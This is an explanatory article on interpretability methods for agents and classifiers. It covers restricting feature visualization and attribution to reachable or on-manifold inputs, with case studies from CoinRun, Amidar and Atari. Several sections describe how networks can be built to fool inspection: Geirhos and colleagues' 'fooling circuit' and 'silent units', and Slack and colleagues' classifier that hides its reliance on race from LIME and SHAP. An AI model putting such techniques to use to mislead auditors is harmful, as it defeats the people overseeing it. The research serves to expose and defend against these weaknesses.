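# Constraining Interpretability Inputs to States an Agent Can Reach

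## Feature visualization, adversarial search and reachable states

Feature visualization generates or selects inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network, and researchers use it to learn what that part responds to. Adversarial search looks for inputs or situations that make a model or an agent fail, or behave in some specified way. Neither method guarantees that the inputs it finds could ever occur. A search over images can produce a pattern of coloured noise that no camera would record, and a search over positions in a video game can produce one that no sequence of moves leads to.

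When a network controls an agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a driving system, the states the agent can reach are fairly well defined, because the environment starts in certain states and changes according to certain rules. Researchers have tried several ways to restrict a search to reachable states, because an explanation based on an impossible input may describe the network correctly but still mislead about what the agent will do.

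### Searching for inputs

A neural network passes its input through layers of small computing elements called units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, and outputs a number called its activation. In a network for recognising images, one unit may have a high activation for many kinds of ball. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, illustrates another unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

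One way to find out what a unit responds to is to pick the images in a dataset that activate it most. The usual alternative, activation maximization, builds an image from scratch. The search starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation *f*(*x*) would change with a small change to each pixel of the image *x* (the gradient), and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises *f*. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as *x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*f*/∂*x*, where *η* sets the step size. Repeating this step leads to a local maximum, an image for which no small change raises *f*. Different starting noise may lead to a different image.

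Left like this, the search tends to produce noise. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty:

*x*\* = argmax [*f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)]

Here *x*\* is the image with the highest score, *R*(*x*) is a regularizer, a number that is large for unnatural images, and *λ* sets its weight. *SALVE* (2025), a recent use of the method, combines two penalties, one on large pixel values and one on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly shifts or distorts the image at every step so that fragile patterns do not survive. Such penalties only approximate naturalness, and Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it is hard to find a regularizer that perfectly matches the structure of natural images. Even a perfect regularizer would score an image only on its appearance, and the formula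 has no term for whether an agent's environment could produce that image.

More regularization is not always better. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a range from unregularized optimization to real dataset images. A real image that activates a unit contains many things, only some of which cause the activation. Unregularized optimization separates these causes from things that merely appear alongside them, but the images it produces are less like those the network sees in real use.

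Adversarial search on an agent usually runs over time. In the Stanford AI Lab's set-up, the system under test acts on its sensor readings in a simulated environment, while an adversary introduces disturbances such as sensor noise, bad weather or the behaviour of another driver. The adversary looks for a sequence of disturbances *X* = [*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ] that ends in failure. Engineers call this falsification. Current work extends it to controllers with rich sensor input. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* recasts the search as planning a path for a "meta-system" wrapped around the controller, which requires fewer test inputs than sampling them one after another. Other adversarial searches alter the pixels of the agent's input directly, without changing the environment. An input altered this way does not result from earlier events in the environment, and nothing ensures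 that the environment could have produced it.

### Policies, states and observations

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. The field's notation often uses *s*, for state, where *o*, for observation, would be correct. The difference matters mainly when someone asks whether an input is possible, because an observation can look possible even if no state could produce it.

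Almost every possible screen image on the Atari 2600 game console corresponds to no state of the console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for this console into test environments for agents. The console's state consists of 1,024 bits of memory plus some registers and timers. The observation is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels with 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits in all. The memory therefore has 2^1,024 possible settings, while the screen has 2^235,200.

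A single frame also omits information. It shows where a ball is, for example, but not which way it is moving. Designers of agents therefore commonly combine several recent frames into one observation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes this practice. A search over such observations has to ensure that the frames are possible as a sequence, because even if each frame is possible on its own, the input is impossible if the player jumps across the board between two of them.

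### Four classes of input

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided an agent's possible states into three sets so that they could test agents in situations that training could not have contained. Let *S* be the set of all states, *S*₀ the permitted starting states, *π* the agent's policy and *α* a small positive probability. On-policy states are those the agent meets with probability greater than *α* when it follows *π* from *S*₀. Reachable states are those it would meet with probability greater than *α* under at least one policy. Off-policy states are reachable but not on-policy, and the remaining states in *S* are unreachable.

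An unreachable state in this sense is still a valid one. Witty and colleagues include in *S* only states covered by the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. If a tester places the game in an unreachable state, play continues under the ordinary rules. Unreachable states test generalization more strictly than off-policy states do, since an agent may have visited any off-policy state during training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that broader training on reachable states could still help an agent handle unreachable ones, by encouraging representations that work in both.

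Random arrangements of pixels belong to a fourth class, inputs that correspond to no state in *S*, and Witty and colleagues would not expect an agent to do well on them. An observation function defines this class exactly. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses one that assigns to each state, in a given version of the environment, a probability distribution over observations. An input belongs to the fourth class if it has probability zero in every state. If the sensors add unbounded noise, every image has some tiny probability, and this class needs a threshold too. The class also depends on how broadly *S* is defined. A screen from the game Breakout matches no state of the game Amidar, but it does match a state in *S* if the agent is supposed to play all Atari games.

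An example simpler than Witty and colleagues' gridworld shows all four classes. An agent starts at the middle of the left edge of a 5×5 grid. At each step it must move one column to the right, straight or diagonally. Its policy is always to go straight. In the diagram, P marks on-policy cells, o marks off-policy cells and x marks unreachable cells.

```
x  x  o  o  o
x  o  o  o  o
P  P  P  P  P
x  o  o  o  o
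x  x  o  o  o
```

Of the 25 cells, 19 are reachable: one in the first column, three in the second and all five in each of the others. The agent's policy takes it through 5 of these, leaving 14 off-policy. The remaining 6 cells are unreachable but valid, because an agent placed in the top left corner, for example, could still move right as usual.

The grid can also be drawn as an image of 25 pixels, white where the agent is and black elsewhere. There are 2^25 = 33,554,432 black-and-white images of that size, and only 25 of them show exactly one agent. The rest show no agent or several, so they correspond to no state. A search that starts from random pixels almost certainly starts from one of these invalid images, and maximizing *f*(*x*) alone doesn't specifically steer it toward a valid one.

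The threshold *α* makes no difference here, because the agent reaches each cell with probability 1 or 0. Suppose instead that it goes straight 98% of the time and takes each diagonal 1% of the time. It then reaches the top cell of the middle column with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. With *α* at one in a thousand, that cell and the other five reachable cells in the top and bottom rows are off-policy, which leaves 13 on-policy cells. With *α* at one in a hundred thousand, all 19 reachable cells are on-policy. The permitted starting cells matter as much as *α*, since the agent can reach the whole grid if it may begin anywhere on the left edge.

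### Reachable, likely and realistic-looking

People who call an input "unrealistic" may mean that it cannot happen, that it hardly ever happens, or that it looks wrong. The probability of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, helps to keep these apart. OpenAI's introduction writes it as

*P*(*τ*|*π*) = *ρ*₀(*s*₀) ∏ *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁|*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) *π*(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

where *ρ*₀ gives the probability of the start, the first factor in the product comes from the environment's rules, and the second comes from the policy. Add up the probabilities of all the trajectories that pass through a state. If some policy brings the total above *α*, the state is reachable. If the agent's own policy makes the total large, the state is likely. Appearance does not enter into the calculation.

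A likely state is always reachable, but a reachable state can be unlikely, and one that looks ordinary can be unreachable. Turning the faces of a solved Rubik's Cube can produce about 43 quintillion positions, all within 20 turns of the solved one. Each looks ordinary, but the chance that a random scramble produces any particular one is negligible. If the cube is taken apart and reassembled with one corner twisted, it looks just as ordinary and its faces still turn. Yet no sequence of turns leads to it from the solved cube, because every turn of a face preserves the total twist of the eight corners, counted in thirds of a full rotation. Eleven out of twelve ways of reassembling the pieces are unreachable for this reason or a similar one.

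In the game Amidar, the player fills in line segments on a board by travelling along them. Witty and colleagues started a trained agent on a board with one segment already filled. The board looks normal, but ordinary play cannot produce it, and the agent scored far worse on it.

States that look wrong may still be reachable. An arithmetic overflow garbles the 256th level of the arcade game Pac-Man, which few players are good enough to reach. Atari games provide a more common example. Machado and colleagues explain that some of these games drew an object only on every other frame, because the slow fading of 1970s television screens hid the gaps. Raw Atari data therefore contains many frames with missing objects, and a filter that rejected them as unrealistic would discard states that the agent constantly visits.

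Safety testing also distinguishes reachable failures from likely ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, lists finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A falsifier that finds a crash shows that the crash is possible in the simulation, but reaching it may have required a very unlikely sequence of disturbances.

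### Models and simulators

Real images fill only a small region of the space of possible pixel arrangements. Researchers call that region the data manifold, and inputs outside it off-manifold. A generative prior is a model of realistic data that restricts or steers a search, usually to keep it near the manifold. Many generative models produce each image from a point in a compact latent space, and a search can move through that space instead of through pixels. In the grid example, a model that had learned to draw exactly one white pixel would cut the search from 33,554,432 images to 25. It could still draw the agent in any of the 6 unreachable cells, since those images also have exactly one white pixel.

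A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained to predict how an environment changes under actions. Developers increasingly propose video generators for this role, but their output can look realistic while showing physically impossible motion. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, gave six generators a text prompt and the first frame of a real recording, then checked a relation between two objects in the same scene. Two blocks of different mass, released together on identical slopes, should reach the bottom at the same moment, because their acceleration, *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*), does not depend on mass. In one generated example the blocks arrived at different times, although a single block sliding down looked plausible. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common benchmark of visual quality. None scored above 0.42 for physical consistency,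 where 1 is perfect, even after the researchers removed videos that did not show the right general kind of motion. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but the physical consistency scores are low on their own scale.

Measuring what is physically possible is also difficult. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. They refined 57.6% of its samples, and their corrections to prompts, recordings and scoring considerably changed the ranking of six generators. The benchmark includes two takes of every experiment, because the same set-up does not unfold identically twice, and it scores generators against that natural variation. Thozhiyoor and colleagues object in general to matching videos against recordings, because a video can differ from the recording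 and still show something that could have happened.

An environment simulator is the program whose rules define the environment, such as a game engine or a physics simulator. The Arcade Learning Environment, for instance, can save a state and restore it later, so a tester can return an agent to a chosen position and let it play on. A state that runs in a simulator is not necessarily reachable. Witty and colleagues built their own version of Amidar so that they could set up boards that play never leads to. A state is proved reachable by a reaching trajectory, which is a permitted start and a sequence of actions that together produce the state. In the grid, the start followed by two upward diagonal moves proves that the top cell of the middle column is reachable.

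For the original Arcade Learning Environment, such a proof is easy to check because the same actions from the same start always give the same result. Proving that no trajectory reaches a state is much harder. With 18 actions available at each of 60 frames per second, Bellemare and colleagues estimated that searching every action sequence one second ahead would take about 10^75 simulation steps. Exhaustive search is infeasible at that size, so a proof of unreachability has to come from the rules, as it does for the cube with a twisted corner.

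## How unconstrained search misleads

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good on the training inputs. It affects the outputs for all other inputs only indirectly. Activation maximization searches all possible inputs for the highest activation, so it often ends in a region where nothing in training kept activations low.

Suppose a vehicle's controller receives its speed from two sensors, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both read between 0 and 1 and always agree. Network G computes the braking force as *x*₁, and network H computes it as 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂. The two networks give the same output on every recorded input, so no test on recorded data can tell them apart. A search over all pairs of readings finds a maximum output of 1 for G and 11 for H. The maximum for H is at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, a pair that never occurs. Gradient ascent on H moves toward this pair from the first step,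 because the gradient (11, −10) has a component perpendicular to the line *x*₁ = *x*₂ that is 21 times as large as its component along the line.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case. If *d* hidden factors determine *n* input features, apart from noise, then real data satisfy *n* − *d* equations. The example has one, *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0. Adding a multiple of the left side of any such equation to any of the network's inputs changes the function but not its output on real data. H is G with 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂) added to its first input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 input numbers, and far fewer factors determine a frame of a simple video game, so a great many functions can agree on real frames and differ on other inputs.

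### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. In 2020, researchers trained a network to play it from single 64-by-64-pixel images. After about two billion time steps, the agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers then applied activation maximization to the network's units. This method produces recognisable patterns for Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network that classifies photographs, but for the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first, which computes simple combinations of neighbouring pixels.

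The researchers tried many ways to improve the visualizations, but none noticeably helped. They randomly shifted the image between steps by more and by less than usual. Because the visualizations tended toward extreme colours such as black, red and cyan, they penalized strong activations in the first layer, which only shrank the area of extreme colour. They searched for images that activated combinations of units, or that produced activations similar to those from a reference image. They also retrained the network on more varied pictures, using randomly generated characters and objects, pixel noise and, briefly, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors).

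The network did have meaningful features, since the researchers identified several from frames of actual play. They attributed the failure to visual shortcuts. CoinRun demands little visual ability, and an agent can play it well by detecting certain small configurations of pixels. These shortcuts work on the narrow range of images the game produces but behave unpredictably in the full space of images, where the search takes place. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. It is consistent with the failure of retraining because, they note, simple shortcuts still solve the game when its images are more varied. Activation maximization had already failed on agents trained to play Atari games.

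### Networks built to give false visualizations

A clear picture unrelated to what a unit normally does would be worse than a cloud of colour, which is useless but unlikely to mislead anyone. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed how to build networks that produce such a picture. They took two units from the last layer of Inception-V1: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They wanted a new unit, A, that would respond to feathers in photographs but whose visualization would show a doughnut.

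Their "fooling circuit" has six units. Unit E is the output of a small extra network, which they trained to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of activation maximization. The other three units combine D, E and F:

B = max(0, D − *k*E)

C = max(0, F + *k*E − *k*)

A = B + C

The constant *k* is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. During activation maximization, E = 0, so C is zero, B equals D, and the search follows D's gradient to an image of a doughnut.

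E's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every unit in the last layer its own copy of the circuit, so that visualizing one unit produced another unit's visualization. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained a fixed picture.

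A second method needs no detector. Activation maximization usually drives activations far above anything that photographs cause, so the size of the activation can itself act as the switch. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added to each unit's output *y* a term

Δ*y* = max(0, *w*(*x*) + *b*)

where *w* is a new filter that combines the unit's own weights with a strong component orthogonal to them. They made *b* negative enough to keep Δ*y* at zero for photographs, and for this reason they call these additions silent units. When the search pushes the activation beyond its natural range, Δ*y* becomes positive and dominates the gradient. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change at all. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise made no difference, so a realistic starting point does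 not by itself keep a search realistic.

Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. A company might do so to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that this scenario may rarely be plausible. They present the methods mainly as proof that a unit's visualization can be independent of its behaviour on photographs.

### Visualizations in an ordinary network

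Geirhos's team next looked for a similar separation in an unaltered network, Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for one class of object, so researchers know what the unit should respond to. The team chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They passed these through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on whether the same units are relatively active in both cases. They scaled it so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

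The visualizations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of a class were about as similar to photographs of unrelated objects as to the visualization of their own class. The score rose only in the last third. Some difference between visualizations and photographs would be harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but it continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

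Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the gap. The team repeated the comparison with NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than a visualization was to a photograph of its class.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their evidence is strong for what it covers, which is one visualization method applied to the last-layer units of one network. The visualizations are not false, since they do activate their units, but they do so by a route that photographs mostly don't take. A visualization can pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a unit may respond only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass,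 and viewers would take the unit for a cow detector. The more recent *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides visualizations with the statistics of real images' features, which makes them easier to understand.

### What a maximum leaves unknown

Even a search that always finds the true maximum has limits. Geirhos and colleagues consider someone who knows where a function *f* is highest and lowest, and its values *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ at those two points, and who wants to predict *f*(*x*) elsewhere. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Their theorem is that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. For any method and any neural network *f*, there is another network *f*′ with the same highest and lowest points for which the method is wrong, at some input, by at least

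(*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

The proof constructs two functions that share these points. Both take inputs from 0 to 1, with a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1. The first stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 by *x* = 0.5 and stays there. At *x* = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction based on the shared points is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. A neural network can represent both functions exactly because they consist of straight pieces. The same pair shows that the shared points aren't even enough to tell whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

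The theorem still holds even if we know that the function never decreases, or that training has fitted the network to some set of data. Prediction becomes reliable only under much stronger assumptions, such as that *f* is a straight line in a single variable.

This is a worst-case result. It assumes that the user knows only the general type of function and the two extreme points, and it measures the error at the worst input. It doesn't account for how likely training is to produce each function, and real networks may be more predictable. In an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people visualizations for a unit and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, but the task was fairly easy because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. People did even better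 when they saw real photographs instead of visualizations.

Restricting the search to real inputs solves part of the problem. Real photographs pass the similarity check by definition, and a reachable state in which an agent crashes proves that it can crash. But a maximum over reachable states is still only one point. Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorem extends to the dataset images that activate a unit most, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten inputs and still differ on inputs close to those. If a unit in the CoinRun network reaches its highest activation on a frame with a coin, it may respond to coins or to any yellow curve of that size.

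The theorem limits what someone can infer from the top inputs alone, but a researcher who has the network can also run it on other inputs. In the previous section's 5×5 grid, she could compute the response in all 19 reachable cells and would not need to predict any of them. Most environments have too many states for that, but a random sample of the states an agent visits shows how a unit usually responds, which its maximum does not.

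### Attributions that depend on impossible inputs

Attribution methods explain a single output by dividing the credit for it among the input features. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the features and measure how the output changes. LIME adds random noise to the features and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP replaces some features with values from other data points. The resulting combinations of features can be impossible. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that in census data, the replacement can produce a husband who has never married.

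In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this with a switch much like the one in the fooling circuit. One of their datasets, COMPAS, describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They built a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone, then added a detector for altered inputs. When the detector flagged an input, a second classifier took over and used only an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME then ranked the invented feature first for every held-out defendant. For 84% of them, SHAP no longer ranked race first.

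The version built to deceive LIME agreed with the original racist classifier on all held-out cases. The version built to deceive SHAP agreed on 91% of them for COMPAS, and on only 75% and 80% for two other datasets. The SHAP result is therefore weaker evidence that two models can behave identically on real data yet receive different explanations. SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic than LIME's, and *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) found that this also makes SHAP easier to defend against the attack.

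Statisticians call a set of models that make similar predictions a Rashomon set. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) treat the original classifier and its disguised versions as members of such a set. They propose that an explanation of a real case should stay the same if a model changes only off the data manifold. Common tests of explanations violate this principle because they too alter features and measure the change in output. The researchers recreated ten disguised models and scored true and false explanations of each. A test that alters the features listed as important in an explanation failed to score the true explanation as better for three of the ten models, and a test that alters the unimportant features failed for seven.

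The paper's own test, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar in that feature, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. AXE scored the true explanation higher for all ten models.

### Keeping attributions on the data manifold

SHAP can also be changed at its source. It is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. With *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

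*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of the other features. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their actual values and the rest vary. Off-manifold Shapley values, the usual kind, draw the rest from the data regardless of *S*. On-manifold Shapley values draw them only from data that match the features in *S*:

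*v*ₒₙ(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*′) | *x*′ agrees with *x* on *S*]

Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The off-manifold value for sex still fell to zero, while the on-manifold values remained similar. They also tested both kinds of explanation on artificial data with 20 features, the first five of which made some points outliers. A correct explanation would give those five the most credit. Off-manifold explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often.

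On-manifold values have their own drawback, as the example of the two speed sensors shows. If speeds in the data are evenly spread, the average output is 0.5. When a vehicle is at full speed, the output is 1, and the method has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the sensors.

| Network | Off-manifold credit for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | On-manifold credit for *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| G = *x*₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
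| H = 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

On the manifold, fixing one sensor's reading also fixes the other's, so the two sensors get equal credit, even in G, which does not use the second sensor. The off-manifold values correctly show how each network is built, but they rely on readings that never occur.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves the general result that if *m* features carry the same information and the model uses only one, on-manifold values give that feature 1/*m* of its credit and divide the rest among the others. An unused feature's credit can even change sign when the data change but the model does not. In a malware detector, adding exact copies of 20 features reduced the originals' credit by 49.5%, close to the predicted 50%. This supports the proof less than it appears to,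 because the detector consisted of decision trees, which can use either of two identical columns. AXE also can't distinguish a feature the model uses from an exact copy, since a copy of the race column would predict the model's outputs as well as race does.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise between on-manifold and off-manifold values in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. It sets features as the off-manifold version does but discards combinations outside a region of plausible data. They tested it on a function that returned its first feature, with a second feature that had a correlation of 0.85 with the first. On-manifold values ranked the second feature as most important for more than 30% of data points, and the compromise did so for 4%. They then changed the function only outside the plausible region. Off-manifold values ranked the second feature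 as most important for more than half the points, and the compromise did so for about 10%. Enlarging the region reduces the error of crediting a correlated feature but makes the explanation easier to manipulate.

Finding the region, or the data that match a given set of features, usually takes another trained model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that someone must verify that model too. Users' judgments of clarity are a poor guide to which version of an explanation to choose. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant the clearest even though it draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

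### What free search can show

Some researchers see little reason to restrict the search. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describes looking only among training and test images as a needless restriction. The main argument for free search is that it can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. If cows always stand on grass, no real photograph can show whether a unit responds to cows or to grass. A free search that produced grass without a cow would show that the unit responds to grass.

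An agent's environment can hide causes in the same way. In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, so a unit that seems to respond to the coin may respond to something else there. If no reachable state contains one without the other, the difference has no effect on what the agent does in that game, but it would matter in a version with the coin somewhere else.

Evidence is mixed on whether free search separates causes in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximized the match between a network's activations and directions that stood for concepts such as cars and horses. The resulting images showed exaggerated features of those concepts, consistent with real examples. But Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, found no evidence that a widely used visualization method gave people a better causal understanding of units than simpler alternatives did.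 Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization alongside real examples to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Free search can also find responses that never appear in recorded data. Network H brakes normally as long as its two sensors agree, and on-manifold values cannot distinguish it from G. If the second sensor can fail and read zero, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 is a reachable input, where the vehicle would command eleven times its normal maximum braking force.

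## Choosing which states the search may use

Whether an input is relevant depends on the claim a researcher wants to test about an agent. In the braking example, the conflicting speed readings matter only if a sensor can fail. The researcher therefore has to decide what she wants a search to show before she runs it, because that determines which inputs the search may use.

| Claim about the agent | Inputs the search may use |
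|---|---|
| It does this in deployment | On-policy states, from the starts that occur in deployment |
| It could do this if other people or agents acted differently | All reachable states |
| It has learned a general concept, or has failed to | Unreachable valid states too, with one factor changed at a time |
| An attacker who controls its raw input could cause this | Any input within the attacker's power |

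The start states used in training can be the wrong ones for claims about deployment. The grid agent that always goes straight visits 5 cells from its usual start, but it can reach all 25 if users may start it anywhere on the left edge.

Other actors can lead an agent into states it rarely or never met in training. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), researchers trained an opponent to beat a fixed victim in simulated robotics games. The opponent could affect the victim's observations only by moving its own body, so everything the victim observed was a natural result of the game. The opponent won reliably after less than 3% of the victim's training steps, and its movements looked almost random. The victim keeps its own policy in such a game, so the relevant states are those the opponent can bring about. The full reachable set also includes states that the agent would reach only under a different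 policy. That larger set is the right one if, for example, a human driver may steer a car anywhere and then hand over control.

An attacker who can change the raw input does not have to follow the environment's rules. In the threat model of *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), the attacker adds a small disturbance *δ*ₜ to the observation at every step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) gives the attacker a set *B*(*s*) of allowed disturbances for each state *s*. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) lets the attacker change the current frame but not frames the agent has already received. If the agent's input consists of four frames, the attacker controls only a quarter of it at first. But someone who puts a sticker on a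 road sign acts through the environment, so the resulting images are reachable.

A failure at an on-policy state counts against the agent under any of the first three claims, but a failure at an unreachable state is not evidence about deployment. However, a proof that no valid state causes a crash also applies to deployment. An average over valid states can't be used as an average over on-policy states, or the reverse, because averages depend on how often each state occurs.

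### The Amidar experiments

An agent that does well at Amidar may have learned to fill in segments wherever they are while avoiding enemies, or it may have memorised a route. It is hard to tell which from ordinary games, because every game begins with the same board and the enemies follow a fixed timetable.

Witty and colleagues could tell them apart with their version of the game, Intervenidar, by moving the player and enemies or changing which of the board's 88 line segments were filled. They tested a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Before play began, they made one of five changes:

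- removing one to four enemies
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- adding a vertical segment
- filling one to four segments
- moving the player to a random free position that was not right next to an enemy.

They recorded the total reward the agent collected and its value-estimate error,

VEE(*s*) = *v̂*(*s*) − *v*_π(*s*)

where *v̂*(*s*) is the network's estimate of future reward from state *s* and *v*_π(*s*) is the reward that its policy actually earns from there. The error is useful because a low reward may only mean that the position is hard. An agent that expects nothing from a hopeless position, and gets nothing, has an error of zero.

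From the normal start, the errors were small and fell about equally above and below zero. From the altered boards, the agent consistently overestimated its future reward. It did worst when segments were filled or the player was moved. In those games it mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a single segment. Difficulty does not explain this, because agents that Witty and colleagues trained on such boards earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with random player positions. Agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so something probably went wrong in that training, and the figure is a poor guide to what a good agent could earn there.

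The team also tested off-policy states from human games, other agents' games, and the agent's own games after 10 or 20 random actions. Games started from the unreachable boards ended sooner and had larger errors. The boards that caused the worst failures also had activations in the network's last layer that were furthest from those for training states.

An agent whose training was varied by starting each game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the original agent on all the altered boards and from positions in human games. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) later had less success with a similar idea in *Explore-Go*, which began every training episode with a period of pure exploration. On Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, this seemed to improve results on new levels in three games, made no clear difference in eleven and may have done slight harm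 in two. They suspect that their exploring agent did not reach enough new states.

No ordinary game of Amidar begins with a filled segment, so the collapse does not mean that the agent will fail in ordinary play. It does show that the agent had not learned to fill segments in general, which the ordinary games had not revealed. A test on unreachable states can therefore be worth running, provided that nobody uses its results to predict how the agent will do in ordinary play.

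### Changing one factor

Unreachable states are mainly useful for separating things that always occur together in play. In Amidar, the displayed score rises as the player fills the board, so recorded games cannot show whether an agent relies on the score display. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed only the displayed score. When they reset it or replaced it with random values every few steps, the agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, even though the display does not affect the enemies or the track.

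Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues examined 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on such maps, and found more direct experimental evidence for only three. They also tested the popular idea that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a gap in the bricks. If they do, the highlighting should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlighting grew weaker when the bricks were moved left and stronger when they were moved right, so it depended heavily on location.

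An intervention can easily change more than intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of moving the player to a new position. By that standard, one of Witty and colleagues' two most striking results is hard to interpret, because moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy and the segments within reach. The boards with filled segments provide clearer evidence.

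Witty and colleagues studied one type of agent in one game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found similar failures across more agents and games by editing the memory of Atari games. About 130 people practised a game and then played both the original and a variant, most of which were meant to be easier. People did better on the variant in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball. Agents had learned to rely on the paddle's position, and they played worse when it stopped moving.

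Some of these variants change the rules as well as the state, for instance by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Witty and colleagues treat rule changes as a separate problem, since an agent may need a different policy for them. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels is closer to their tests.

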